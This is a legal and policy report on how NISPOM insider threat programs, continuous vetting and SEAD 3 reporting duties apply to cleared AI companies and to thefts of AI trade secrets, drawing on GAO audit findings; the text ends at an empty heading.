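# Insider threat programs and continuous vetting, tested against thefts of AI trade secrets

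## What the security rules protect and whom they bind

An insider threat program is an organization's system for noticing when someone with authorized access, such as an employee, may be about to steal from it, leak its secrets or hurt people there. The US government applies continuous vetting to people who hold security clearances. Investigators used to review them once and then again after five or ten years, but automated checks of government and commercial records now run in between. Companies that handle classified information must operate insider threat programs and report on their cleared employees, who also go through continuous vetting.

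Thefts of AI technology have drawn new attention to these rules. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets, and there have been other cases like his. Whether the system that guards military secrets could have caught him is largely a legal question. The system applies to classified information and the people with permission to see it, and the files in nearly all the AI cases were not classified.

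### Classified information and trade secrets

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as needing protection for national security. The rules for private companies are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), usually called the NISPOM rule. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Only officials with written authority may originally classify information. A contractor's staff can carry existing markings over into a new document, but they cannot classify something of their own.

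Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, further limits it to information that belongs to the government, comes from work done by or for it, or is under its control. An AI company therefore couldn't classify its own model weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) as Secret, even if it considered them more dangerous than most Secret documents. Nuclear weapons design is the exception, because Congress restricted all data on that subject in the Atomic Energy Act, whoever produced it.

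A trade secret is business information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. No official has to designate it. Chip designs, training code and model weights can all qualify. The owner chooses the protective steps, and no agency inspects them. A court examines them only after someone sues or a prosecutor brings charges. A company may well hold classified information and trade secrets on separate networks, and an engineer can spend a career there without seeing anything classified.

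Prosecutors in the AI cases rely mostly on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two offenses. The first, theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832), covers a person who knowingly takes, copies, sends or receives a trade secret without authorization. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the offense would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum prison term is ten years.

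Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) covers the same acts of taking, but the defendant must also have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a foreign "instrumentality", meaning an organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. The benefit need not be economic. The maximum prison sentence rises to fifteen years. An engineer who copies chip designs for a rival in Texas has committed trade secret theft. If she takes the same files to a foreign government's laboratory, knowing that the government runs it, she has committed economic espionage. A private foreign startup that hopes for state money is a harder case, which will depend on whether she intended or knew that the theft would benefit the government.

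Both offenses apply to everyone, cleared or not. Criminal statutes deter and punish theft but do not require companies to watch for it, whereas the clearance rules impose such duties on the companies they cover.

### How a company comes under the clearance rules

Before the 1990s, a company with several government customers might need different types of safe for the same classified item, depending on whose contract it was. An estimated 21 agencies set their own requirements, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that turned the manual into a regulation. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in 1990 that led to the National Industrial Security Program, a single set of rules for classified information in private hands. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, administers the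 program for itself and for the 33 other agencies that had joined by 2020. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does the day-to-day work. In 2020, it oversaw about 12,500 cleared entities, counting branches and subsidiaries as well as headquarters.

The process starts when a government office decides that a contract will require access to classified information. The office then checks whether the company it has chosen already holds a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company may have such access. Despite the name, the clearance belongs to a legal entity more than to a building. If the company has no clearance, the office must sponsor it for one. A contractor that already holds a clearance can also sponsor a subcontractor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company cannot apply for itself, so an AI developer that wanted government vetting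 for its researchers purely to protect its own model weights could not get it by request.

DCSA then examines the company, which must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories and have a record of honest dealing. The company files a form on foreign ownership, control or influence so that DCSA can judge whether a foreign interest could steer it. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat program all need clearances. The company also signs an agreement to follow the NISPOM rule and accept inspections. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice.

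Ordinary employees enter the process only after that. A personnel clearance is the government's decision that a particular person may have access to classified information up to a certain level. A cleared employee must still sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing any classified document, and may see only those the work requires. Under the rule, contractors must request clearances for the minimum number of people they need and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". Non-citizens are shut out, except for the few who receive a narrow permission called a limited access authorization.

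While a company holds a clearance, DCSA conducts recurring security reviews, sometimes unannounced, and the company inspects itself at least once a year. DCSA can end the clearance if the company no longer needs classified access.

### Where the insider rules came from

For most of the program's early years, contractors had no duty to run an insider threat program. That began to change after 2010, when Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with a clearance, passed hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, which published them. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587. The order required federal agencies to set up insider threat programs that would also cover contractors with access to classified information, according to *Insider Threat Program for Licensees* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees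 cleared companies in its field.

DCSA's *Insider Threat* presents the insider threat requirement for contractors as a response to the Washington Navy Yard shooting of September 16, 2013, in which Aaron Alexis, a defense subcontractor's employee with a Secret clearance, killed twelve people. The requirement took effect on May 18, 2016, as an amendment to the NISPOM, and inspectors began checking for compliance that December. At the time, the NISPOM was a manual that bound companies through their contracts. It became a federal regulation on February 24, 2021, and the regulation also incorporated Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which lists what clearance holders must report about themselves and others.

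A leaker and a gunman, both with clearances, shaped the rules that people now test against the theft of commercial software, and the definitions reflect that history. In everyday security language, an insider is anyone with authorized access who uses it, or could use it, to harm the organization. The NISPOM rule limits the term to "cleared contractor personnel" with authorized access to any government or contractor resource. It defines an insider threat as the risk that such a person will harm the national security of the United States. Damage to the contractor's own information can count, but only so far as it affects the duty to protect classified material.

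### Which AI companies hold clearances

Finding out which frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable models) are inside this system takes some research, partly because contractors may not use a facility clearance for advertising. Lawsuits are among the better sources, and so are job postings, because contractors may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the clearest public record because of a dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin's March 2026 order, *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, records that DCSA had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Defense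 and intelligence agencies had used Claude through the data company Palantir since November 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

It is unclear how much classified work Anthropic will keep. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to leave the company's label as a supply chain risk in place, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That summer, a judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally in a case about a parallel designation. The label does not itself cancel a facility clearance. In August 2026, Anthropic was still recruiting for the team that manages its clearances, and its *Personnel Security Management Specialist* posting covered contracts with both defense and intelligence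 agencies. But a clearance depends on a continuing need for access, so a long enough exclusion from classified work could end it.

Strong but indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI holds a facility clearance. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces a deal to deploy OpenAI's models in classified environments, with cleared engineers helping the government and cleared safety researchers involved. OpenAI's posting *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that manages employees' clearances and keeps records in the government's industrial security databases. Neither document explicitly mentions a facility clearance, but a contractor's employees may not see classified information until the contractor itself has been approved.

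It is less clear whom the rules bind at other firms. On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements to put AI on its classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, and added Oracle within hours, according to Enterprise DNA's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026). Those agreements concern where software may run. They make it likely that some people at each firm hold clearances, but they do not show which legal entity holds the facility clearance. DCSA processes a parent and its subsidiary separately, so a cleared subsidiary that sells to the government does not bring the parent's researchers under the rules.

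None of these companies seems to have published the share of its staff who hold clearances. The best clue, a small one, comes from Anthropic, which told applicants for a job on its industrial security team in August 2026 that the successful candidate would be only the team's second hire since the program began. A team of that size probably looks after dozens of cleared people, or perhaps a few hundred, though this is only a guess from staffing. The requirement to keep clearances to a minimum also makes a low number more likely.

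Some of those cleared people work on the models themselves. OpenAI's agreement involves safety and alignment researchers, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that cleared staff had taken part in development at Anthropic, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. So some cleared staff also have access to valuable code, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

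### An engineer without a clearance

Suppose an engineer writes training code for a commercial chatbot at a company with a Top Secret facility clearance. She has never applied for a personal clearance. How much of the NISPOM rule applies to her?

The security rules require very little for an employee without a clearance, even at a company that must run an insider threat program. She is not an insider under the Code of Federal Regulations, so the program has no duty to look for warning signs in her conduct. The compulsory insider threat training is for cleared employees. She need not report foreign travel or foreign contacts, because in industry SEAD 3 applies only to people whom the government has found eligible for access. If she suddenly comes into money she cannot explain, her employer need not tell DCSA, because the duty to report adverse information (information that casts doubt on a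 person's reliability) also covers only cleared staff. The government runs no continuous checks on her. The rules require user activity monitoring (recording and reviewing what people do on a computer system) only on classified systems, as the NRC sets out for its own licensees, and her code is not on one.

The company does have two reporting duties that could apply to her. It must report any attempt by her or anyone else to get at classified information. It must also report promptly in writing to the FBI any "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of its locations, with no exception for uncleared staff or commercial code. The rule does not define espionage, but the term very likely covers passing training code to a foreign government and very likely does not cover taking it to a local competitor. Both duties begin only when the information comes to the company's attention. The NISPOM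 rule would impose neither duty on a company without a facility clearance.

Now suppose the company puts the same engineer on a defense project for one day a week and she receives a Secret clearance. Her work on the chatbot is the same, but she is now an insider with respect to any contractor resource, including the commercial code. She must report her foreign travel, her employer must report adverse information about her wherever it arises, and the government begins running automated checks on her. The mandatory monitoring still covers only the classified system she uses on that one day. If she copies the chatbot's code on one of the other four days, any alert will have to come from controls the company chose to install.

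## The insider threat program a cleared contractor must run

One sentence of the NISPOM rule requires every cleared contractor to run an insider threat program. That sentence, in paragraph (d) of eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* (the government's online text as of July 2026), requires the program to "gather, integrate, and report relevant and available information" that points to a potential or actual insider threat. Other paragraphs of section 117.7 put a senior official in charge and require a yearly self-inspection. Section 117.12 covers training, and section 117.18 covers computer systems.

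The rule does not specify software, staffing or what counts as suspicious, so the same few lines apply to a five-person engineering firm and a company with thousands of engineers. Guidance fills some of the gaps, most recently DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), dated May 20. The letter opens with a disclaimer that it does not have the force of law, but contractors still have good reason to follow it, because paragraph (d) refers them to such guidance and DCSA assesses whether their programs comply.

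### The senior official and the written plan

Paragraph (b) requires the company's most senior manager to appoint an employee as insider threat program senior official, who sets up and runs the program. The official must hold a clearance at the same level as the company's and, except in unusual circumstances, be a US citizen. DCSA adds that the official must have the authority to manage the program. The facility security officer, who directs the protection of classified material, can also serve as the senior official. If the company appoints someone else, the security officer must still be an integral member of the program.

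A group of related companies can share one official and one program. Each cleared company must appoint that official separately, and the official must give DCSA a plan for running the program across the group. The program does not cover uncleared affiliates, which could include an AI developer's main research lab.

The legal basis for the written plan is less clear. DCSA's letter requires written procedures for deterring and detecting insider threats and cites paragraph (b)(4), but that paragraph mentions a plan only for corporate groups. Paragraph (e) looks like a better source, since it requires contractors to put procedures in writing when the overseeing agency finds this necessary to protect classified information. Few contractors are likely to dispute the citation, and the plan is easy to produce because DCSA points them to a sample.

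### Gathering records from across the company

Different departments usually hold different parts of an insider case. For example, human resources knows that an engineer resigned on Monday, and the IT department has a log of the files he copied on Sunday. Either fact alone is fairly ordinary, so the program exists to make sure that somebody sees both.

The Defense Security Service's *Industrial Security Letter* (2016), from an agency that later merged into DCSA, required procedures for sharing information among departments such as human resources, security, information assurance (the protection of computer systems) and legal. The 2026 letter has no such list and calls only for a program that enables gathering, integration and reporting. Paragraph (f) of section 117.7 still requires the contractor to hand over, on request, security, cybersecurity and human resources records that bear on insider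 threat when federal investigators are looking into a present or former employee.

The scope of the duty to gather information depends on what counts as "relevant" and "available". The 2016 letter tied relevance to the 13 adjudicative guidelines, the criteria the government uses to decide who may hold a clearance. The 2026 letter refers contractors to Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which now contains those guidelines. One of them covers mishandling proprietary as well as classified information, so if a cleared engineer copies chatbot code against company policy, the program should probably treat that as relevant. "Available" seems to mean information the company already has, because paragraph (d) does not require anyone to create new records about staff.

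Contractors are less sure what the government will share with them in return. In March 2026 LaToya Coleman, an industry member of the industrial security program's advisory committee, asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) for an update on its policy for sharing insider threat information, according to the committee's meeting report, NISPPAC (2026).

An insider threat program differs from data-loss prevention software, which many companies already own, because it combines records. The software monitors files as they leave and blocks or flags those that match a rule, such as source code going to a personal email account. It works from the file and its destination, so a resignation letter in the human resources system doesn't affect the result unless someone connects the two. The federal catalog of security controls, as STIG Viewer reproduces it, describes an insider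 threat program as the central analysis of both technical and non-technical information. The National Insider Threat Task Force's manual for federal agencies, *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), similarly separates network monitoring from integration, analysis and response, with a chapter on each.

A background check, by contrast, covers a person's past, including criminal records, debts and foreign ties. The government conducts the check for clearance holders. An engineer with a clean history can pass it and still copy files soon afterward.

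### Training

A company must train newly cleared employees on insider threats before they see anything classified, and every year after that. Under section 117.12(g) of the Code of Federal Regulations, the training must cover at least how adversaries recruit insiders and collect classified information, which behavior should worry a colleague, and how to report it. People who work on the program need further training in counterintelligence, responding to a suspected insider, the privacy law that governs the records they collect, and the consequences of misusing those records. A company can write its own courses or use DCSA's.

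Contractor staff completed 338,136 courses related to the industrial security program in fiscal year 2025, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. That total covers every security topic and doesn't show that the courses lead people to report more. An engineer's teammates are well placed to notice odd behavior, but at an AI company where few staff hold clearances, most of them would not have been required to take the training.

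### Which networks the company must monitor

A cleared contractor must monitor user activity on its classified systems, but the requirement does not cover the corporate network, where an AI company would normally keep its commercial code and model weights.

The drafting does leave some room for argument. Section 117.18(b)(4) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires policies on key parts of the insider threat program, with user activity monitoring as an example, and the word "classified" does not appear there. Someone could read it as covering every network the contractor owns. But the rest of the section points the other way:

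- Paragraph (a)(1) introduces the subject as contractor systems that handle classified information.
- Paragraph (c)(1) has the company certify its security program for systems of that kind.
- Paragraph (c)(4) makes users subject to monitoring on "any classified network".
- Paragraph (f) leaves even unclassified systems that hold sensitive government information outside the rule's requirements.

The history also supports the narrow reading. Paragraph 117.7(d) ties contractors' programs to the minimum standards that the White House issued for federal agencies in 2012. Those standards required agencies to monitor and audit user activity on classified networks, according to ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019). The Defense Security Service applied the monitoring requirement to "classified information systems" in its 2016 letter, and DCSA asks for controls on the same systems in its public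 list of minimum requirements. The government does not seem to have required such monitoring on its own unclassified networks either. Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*, a commentary from 2021 or later, found no directive requiring it, though it recommended the practice.

DCSA's 2026 letter does not mention user activity monitoring, although DCSA had planned to make it one of five principles for grading contractors' programs. But the letter lacks the force of law and cannot repeal section 117.18, so contractors must still monitor user activity on classified systems.

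Many cleared companies have no network that the monitoring duty would cover. According to GAO, about 8,000 cleared facilities hold no classified material or classified computer systems. Their staff see classified information at government sites or at another contractor's. An AI company in this position could probably comply without monitoring any of its own computers.

Contracts can add duties on unclassified systems. A defense contract may require the company to report cyber incidents and to protect controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive material that is not classified. The category excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from a federal agency nor was created for one. The weights of a commercial model would normally fall outside it, although those of a model built to order for the Pentagon might not.

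A company's duty to gather information is broader than its duty to monitor, because a cleared engineer is also an insider on the corporate network. The company does not have to log downloads there, but if it already does so for its own reasons, the insider threat program should be able to use those logs. The company also cannot safely ignore what it learns from them about cleared staff, so a company that monitors more may have more to report.

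The NISPOM rule does not stop a company from choosing to monitor its corporate network, but general privacy and labor laws limit how it can do so. Federal wiretap law allows an employer to intercept messages if one party consents, and employers usually get that consent through a signed policy or a notice at login. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and California requires larger businesses to tell employees what personal information they collect. Federal labor law restricts spying on union organizing. Within those limits, a US company can generally record which files an engineer opens on a company laptop, block USB drives and flag uploads to personal accounts, whether or not the engineer holds a clearance. If a company leaves its model code unmonitored, the reasons are mostly cost and culture rather than law.

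### One download, followed through the program

Suppose a cleared engineer copies 3,000 files from a classified system to a removable drive. The system logs the copying under her user name. The company must use login banners and user agreements to make sure users like her know their responsibilities. The results of monitoring can be used against her in criminal, security or administrative proceedings.

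How soon anyone notices the entry depends on the company, because the rule permits either automated or manual monitoring. Software might raise an alert within seconds, or an administrator might find the entry weeks later. Only privileged users, the people trusted with security functions on the system, may see the monitoring logs. The information system security manager, who oversees security on the classified system, checks for an innocent explanation such as a backup or a delivery to the customer. The rule requires in general terms that this manager coordinate with the insider threat senior official, but the company's own plan has to specify who calls whom and how quickly.

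The senior official now checks other records. Human resources confirms that the engineer resigned last week, and the security office finds two earlier violations in her file. Section 117.8(e) requires the company to track violations by cleared staff so that it can spot patterns. Nobody had asked for a backup. The download might have been routine, but it is now a serious concern, mostly because of records kept outside the computer system.

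Because classified information may be at risk, the company must begin a preliminary inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or a suspected compromise, the company promptly sends DCSA an initial report, and later a final one that names the person responsible and describes any disciplinary action. It must also report adverse information about that person. If the facts suggest possible espionage, the company must also send the FBI a written report, with a copy to DCSA. It can telephone the FBI first.

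The company can cut off her access the same night, without waiting for an answer, because it controls the account and decides whether she needs the files for her work. Only the government can suspend or revoke her clearance.

Now suppose the same engineer copies 3,000 files of commercial chatbot code from the corporate network. The company's response may never start, because no rule requires anyone to log the download. If the company's own software catches it, the senior official should again combine the alert with the resignation and the earlier violations. There is no inquiry into lost classified information, because none is missing. The company would very likely still have to report her to DCSA, since copying an employer's secrets casts doubt on a cleared person's reliability, and it would have to tell the FBI if espionage looked possible.

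### Self-inspection and DCSA reviews

Section 117.7(h) requires the company's yearly self-inspection to cover the insider threat program. The company writes a report of its findings and fixes and keeps it until DCSA has finished its next review. The senior manager must certify to DCSA in writing that the inspection took place, that the company took suitable corrective action and that management fully supports the security program. The certification puts a named executive on record, but the company is still assessing its own program.

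DCSA provides the outside check through its reviews. Its industrial security representatives examine the company's overall program, and separate specialists assess its classified computer systems. The reviewers then rate the company and set a timetable for correcting any weaknesses. A company can lose its facility clearance over some findings.

Reviewers check whether the insider threat program meets DCSA's minimum requirements: a senior official, trained staff, controls on classified systems, and the ability to gather and report information from across the facility. They can confirm an appointment or a training record in minutes, but judging whether the program would detect a careful thief is much harder. DCSA's planned grading system might have helped them judge this, but the 2026 letter contains only minimum standards and lists the government's framework for more mature programs as an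 optional resource.

DCSA may inspect a cleared AI developer sooner than most companies. Its staff told GAO that they give priority to facilities with critical technologies. Inspectors can examine any area under the contractor's control, but they are there to verify that the company protects classified information and follows the NISPOM rule. They have no mandate to judge how well it guards a commercial model.

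### What GAO found in 2026

GAO published its audit of this oversight (GAO-26-107861) in April 2026. DCSA largely stopped visiting companies during the pandemic. The number of completed reviews has since recovered, but it leveled off in 2025 even as spending and staff grew.

| Fiscal year | Spending on industrial security ($ million) | Staff | Completed security reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 109.4 | 400 | 49 |
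| 2022 | 103.7 | 412 | 2,775 |
| 2023 | 102.8 | 394 | 3,618 |
| 2024 | 139.0 | 403 | 4,692 |
| 2025 | 163.2 | 479 | 4,634 |

Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. At the 2025 pace, the average wait would be between two and three years. The low end of that range counts only the 9,611 contractor-owned facilities that DCSA was responsible for reviewing in fiscal year 2023, and the high end counts all 12,500 cleared facilities. In 2023 the agency completed only about a third of the reviews it was supposed to do. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed.

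In September 2025, DCSA had 1,032 vulnerabilities open, meaning weaknesses that break the NISPOM rule and that someone could exploit to reach classified information. The largest category, with 231, was procedures, which includes insider threat procedures and several other kinds. Another 204 involved training and briefings, and 137 involved reporting. GAO does not count insider threat failings separately, so it is unclear from these figures how many insider threat programs fall short.

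DCSA also recorded 815 security violations during the year. Contractors self-reported most of them. Most involved classified information turning up on an unclassified system, which is a different problem from a trusted employee stealing files.

The most direct evidence about insider threat programs comes from DCSA's field staff. In April and May 2025, GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of them, about a quarter of the regional workforce. In six of the groups, participants said that many contractors do not implement their programs effectively. One participant described programs that exist on paper with no plan for carrying them out. Another had asked a five-person company about its program and was told "we look at each other and that's it". That may be a reasonable control for five people in one office, but it would not work at a large AI lab.

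GAO counted a theme for a group if even one participant raised it, so the complaint could have come from as few as six people, and these comments can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Still, the participants' job is to oversee such programs, and the weaknesses they describe are what one would expect from a rule that a company can largely satisfy with an appointment, a document and an annual course. Participants in six groups also said that a poor self-inspection is usually a sign of wider problems.

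Much of the oversight is remote. A remote center oversees about 5,000 facilities that hold no classified material, and in June 2025 it had a staff of 11 government employees and 47 contractors. All 12 groups criticized the center. DCSA planned to increase remote reviews from 100 in fiscal year 2025 to between 800 and 1,200 the following year, but participants in eight groups considered on-site visits critical for finding problems.

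DCSA blames a shortage of staff. In 2023 it told the Pentagon that it had the resources for only 25 to 30 percent of the oversight it was required to do, and its preferred solution would have added 436 field staff. By September 2025 the responsible Pentagon office had adopted none of the agency's proposals. Its officials replied that the request had little connection to policy requirements and lacked supporting data. Meanwhile, DCSA has spent $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year vetting individuals, roughly ten times what it spends overseeing companies.

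GAO recommended better analytical tools for field staff, a plan to deal with the staffing risk, a full assessment of the remote center, and more user involvement in designing DCSA's new database. The Defense Department agreed to all four recommendations. It was also considering changing how often companies need a review, and GAO suggested that accepting fewer reviews would be one legitimate response to the staffing problem.

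## What cleared employees and their employers must report

An insider threat program can combine only the information it receives, much of which comes from reports by individuals. Clearance holders must report certain events in their own lives, such as an arrest or a holiday abroad, as well as worrying conduct by other clearance holders. Employers must separately pass information to DCSA and, if they suspect espionage, to the FBI.

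SEAD 3 sets the reporting duties of cleared employees. The Director of National Intelligence issued it as Security Executive Agent (2017). Section 117.8 of the NISPOM rule sets the company's own duties.

### What clearance holders report about themselves

Employees must report for as long as the government considers them eligible for access to classified information, even if they aren't currently doing classified work. An engineer who finished her last classified project a year ago must still report if she remains eligible. She must report an activity before she takes part in it or, failing that, as soon as possible after it starts.

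SEAD 3 requires all clearance holders to report private foreign travel and close foreign contacts. It adds one list of reportable activities for people with Confidential or Secret access and a longer one for people with Top Secret access.

| Event in the person's own life | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Private foreign travel | Yes | Yes |
| Close ties with a foreign national, or any contact with foreign intelligence | Yes | Yes |
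| Foreign citizenship or a foreign passport | Yes | Yes |
| An approach from someone seeking classified information | Yes | Yes |
| Arrest, or treatment for alcohol or drugs | Yes | Yes |
| Bankruptcy, or a debt more than 120 days late | Yes | Yes |
| An unusual gain of $10,000 or more | No | Yes |
| Direct involvement in a foreign business | No | Yes |
| A foreign bank account | No | Yes |
| Foreign property | No | Yes |
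| Voting in a foreign election | No | Yes |
| Marriage, a live-in partner or a long-term foreign roommate | No | Yes |

The rules on money are a little odd. An engineer with a Secret clearance must report a bankruptcy but need not report a sudden fortune, though her cleared colleagues must report her "unexplained affluence" if they notice it.

### A second job at a foreign start-up

According to prosecutors, Linwei Ding held roles at two Chinese start-ups while he worked for Google. He was outside the clearance system, but a cleared employee who did the same would face very different reporting requirements depending on their level of clearance.

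In SEAD 3, direct involvement in foreign business, foreign bank accounts and foreign property appear only on the Top Secret list. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, a summary table for contractors, has a "no" for Secret and a "yes" for Top Secret against all three. (The aid misprints foreign business as "financial business", but it cites the correct paragraph.)

An engineer with Top Secret access who agrees to become chief technology officer of a start-up in Shanghai must report the role, preferably before she starts. Her report must name the company and its country and describe her involvement. An engineer with Secret access could take the same job, open a bank account there for her salary and buy an apartment there, and SEAD 3 would not require her to report any of it under those headings. An employee's reporting duties depend on her own level of access, even if her employer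 has a Top Secret facility clearance.

The government might still learn about the job in other ways. If she flies to Shanghai to meet investors, she must list in her travel report any planned contacts with foreign companies and the reasons for them. Her cofounder may count as a close foreign contact. Agencies can also require more reporting than SEAD 3 does. The clearance application questionnaire also asks about foreign business, so she should have to disclose the job when she next completes one, though that could be years away.

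The government would care about the job, because one of the 13 adjudicative guidelines covers outside activities, including work for foreign organizations. DCSA tells contractors to use those guidelines to decide what counts as adverse information, according to ClearanceJobs' *Update on Reporting Requirements for Cleared Personnel*. An employer that discovered the job would therefore probably have to report it, even though the engineer herself did not.

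SEAD 3 does not define "direct involvement". A salaried post or a founder's stake surely qualifies, and a few shares in a foreign carmaker probably don't. Unpaid advice to a friend's company is harder to classify. The word "foreign" leaves out domestic competitors, so a clearance holder at any level could secretly agree to join a rival in California without having to report it under SEAD 3.

### Foreign travel

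Before a private trip abroad, a contractor's employee gives her security officer a complete itinerary and her passport details. DCSA's *SEAD3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting and Activities Checklist* (2022) also calls for the names of any foreign traveling companions and planned contacts with foreign governments, companies or citizens. After the trip, she reports unplanned contacts, suspicious incidents and any trouble with customs or the police.

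She has five business days after her return to report a change to the itinerary or an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico. In an emergency she can tell her supervisor before she leaves and file the full report within the same five days. Puerto Rico, Guam and other US territories don't count as foreign.

SEAD 3 also requires agencies to approve trips in advance unless they have waived that requirement, and an agency can refuse a trip that poses an unacceptable risk. Contractors, though, seem mostly to notify the government rather than wait for its approval. DCSA lets companies upload their employees' trips in batches, up to 30 days apart, so the government may learn of a trip only after the traveler is home. If an engineer tells her security officer on March 8 that she is flying on March 10, her trip might not appear in DCSA's records until early April.

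DCSA created the batch tool because companies had warned about the work of entering every trip individually for more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. The Defense Department delayed the travel requirement for its contractors until August 24, 2022, a year after the rest of the NISPOM rule's requirements took effect, so that the tool would be ready.

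### Relationships with foreign nationals

Clearance holders must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence organization. They must also report a continuing association with someone they know to be a foreign national if it involves affection, personal obligation or intimate contact, as well as contact with a foreign national that involves exchanging personal information. These rules apply whether the two people meet in person or only online. Limited or casual contact in public is exempt.

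The report gives the person's name, citizenship and occupation, and describes the relationship and how often the two are in touch. After that, the clearance holder needs to update it only if the relationship changes significantly.

SEAD 3 defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or US national. This includes permanent residents, however long they have lived in the country, and colleagues on work visas. At an AI lab with many researchers from abroad, a cleared engineer who read the definition literally might have to report many of her friends. Agencies set separate rules for contacts that are part of someone's official duties, but it is unclear whether work on a commercial chatbot would qualify.

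Clearance holders must report intimate contact even if they suspect nothing. The security risk of such relationships became news in November 2026 because of reports about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang told lawmakers he did not believe she was a spy, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). President Trump, citing the attorney general, said there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law, as Orton reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026).

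### What clearance holders report about colleagues

SEAD 3 also requires clearance holders to report certain conduct by other clearance holders:

- refusing to follow rules or cooperate with security requirements
- unexplained wealth or excessive debt
- alcohol abuse or illegal drug use
- apparent mental health problems, if there is reason to believe they could affect the person's ability to protect information
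- criminal conduct
- misuse of government property or computer systems
- anything else that raises doubts about the person's continued eligibility

The last item is broad enough to include a colleague who copies commercial code to a personal account. Such copying may also be criminal conduct.

But the duty applies only when both the observer and the person observed hold clearances. On a 20-person team with two cleared members, it covers two of the 380 possible pairings of an observer with someone to observe. If half the team held clearances, it would cover 90, or just under a quarter. Since few people at frontier AI companies seem to hold clearances, peer reporting under SEAD 3 probably covers very little of what happens on a commercial team.

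Some employees may not want to report a colleague through their own company. Federal agencies run hotlines they can use instead, and contractors must tell their staff about these hotlines.

### What the company reports

The company's broadest duty is to report adverse information to DCSA when it learns of it, wherever the conduct took place. The Code of Federal Regulations defines adverse information as anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character, indicates that she is an insider threat, or suggests that she may be less able to protect classified information or that her access to it may clearly conflict with the interest of national security.

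An employer's duty to report continues after a cleared employee leaves. If a company discovers in June that an engineer who resigned in May had copied its files, it must still report her. The report could matter a great deal to the next contractor that wants to give her classified work.

A company must not base these reports on rumor or innuendo. If a teammate has heard that an engineer runs a business in Shenzhen, the company probably can't report that to DCSA until it has firmer evidence, such as the business's website with her photograph on it. Its insider threat program can look into the story in the meantime. The rule also cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 appeals court decision, for the principle that a contractor may not be liable for defamation when it makes a report the government requires.

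Companies must also report suspicious contacts. These include any attempt to get unauthorized access to classified information, any effort to elicit information from a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting the employee. The nationality of the person asking for information does not matter.

The company's duty looks wider here than the employee's. SEAD 3 requires her to report attempts to obtain classified information or other information that the law specifically prohibits her from disclosing. The company's rule refers to efforts "to elicit information" without specifying what kind. If a recruiter from a foreign lab questions her closely about an unclassified training method, the company might have to report the conversation even though SEAD 3 might not require her to mention it. The company would then have to find out some other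 way.

The company must make a routine report to DCSA when a cleared employee dies, changes her name or citizenship, or leaves. Reporting that an engineer has left does not require anyone to check what she took with her. The company must also report talks that could put it under foreign control.

The duty to report possible espionage to the FBI extends to sabotage, terrorism and subversive activities.

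The cyber incident rules add little protection for commercial code. A contractor with classified defense contracts must immediately report any cyber incident on a classified system that DCSA has approved. It must describe the technique used, provide a sample of any malicious software it isolated, and summarize the defense information at risk. On unclassified systems, it has to report only what its contracts require. The Defense Department can ask to examine the contractor's equipment, but the contractor has to allow this only to determine whether information created by or for the department was stolen.

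### What happens to a report

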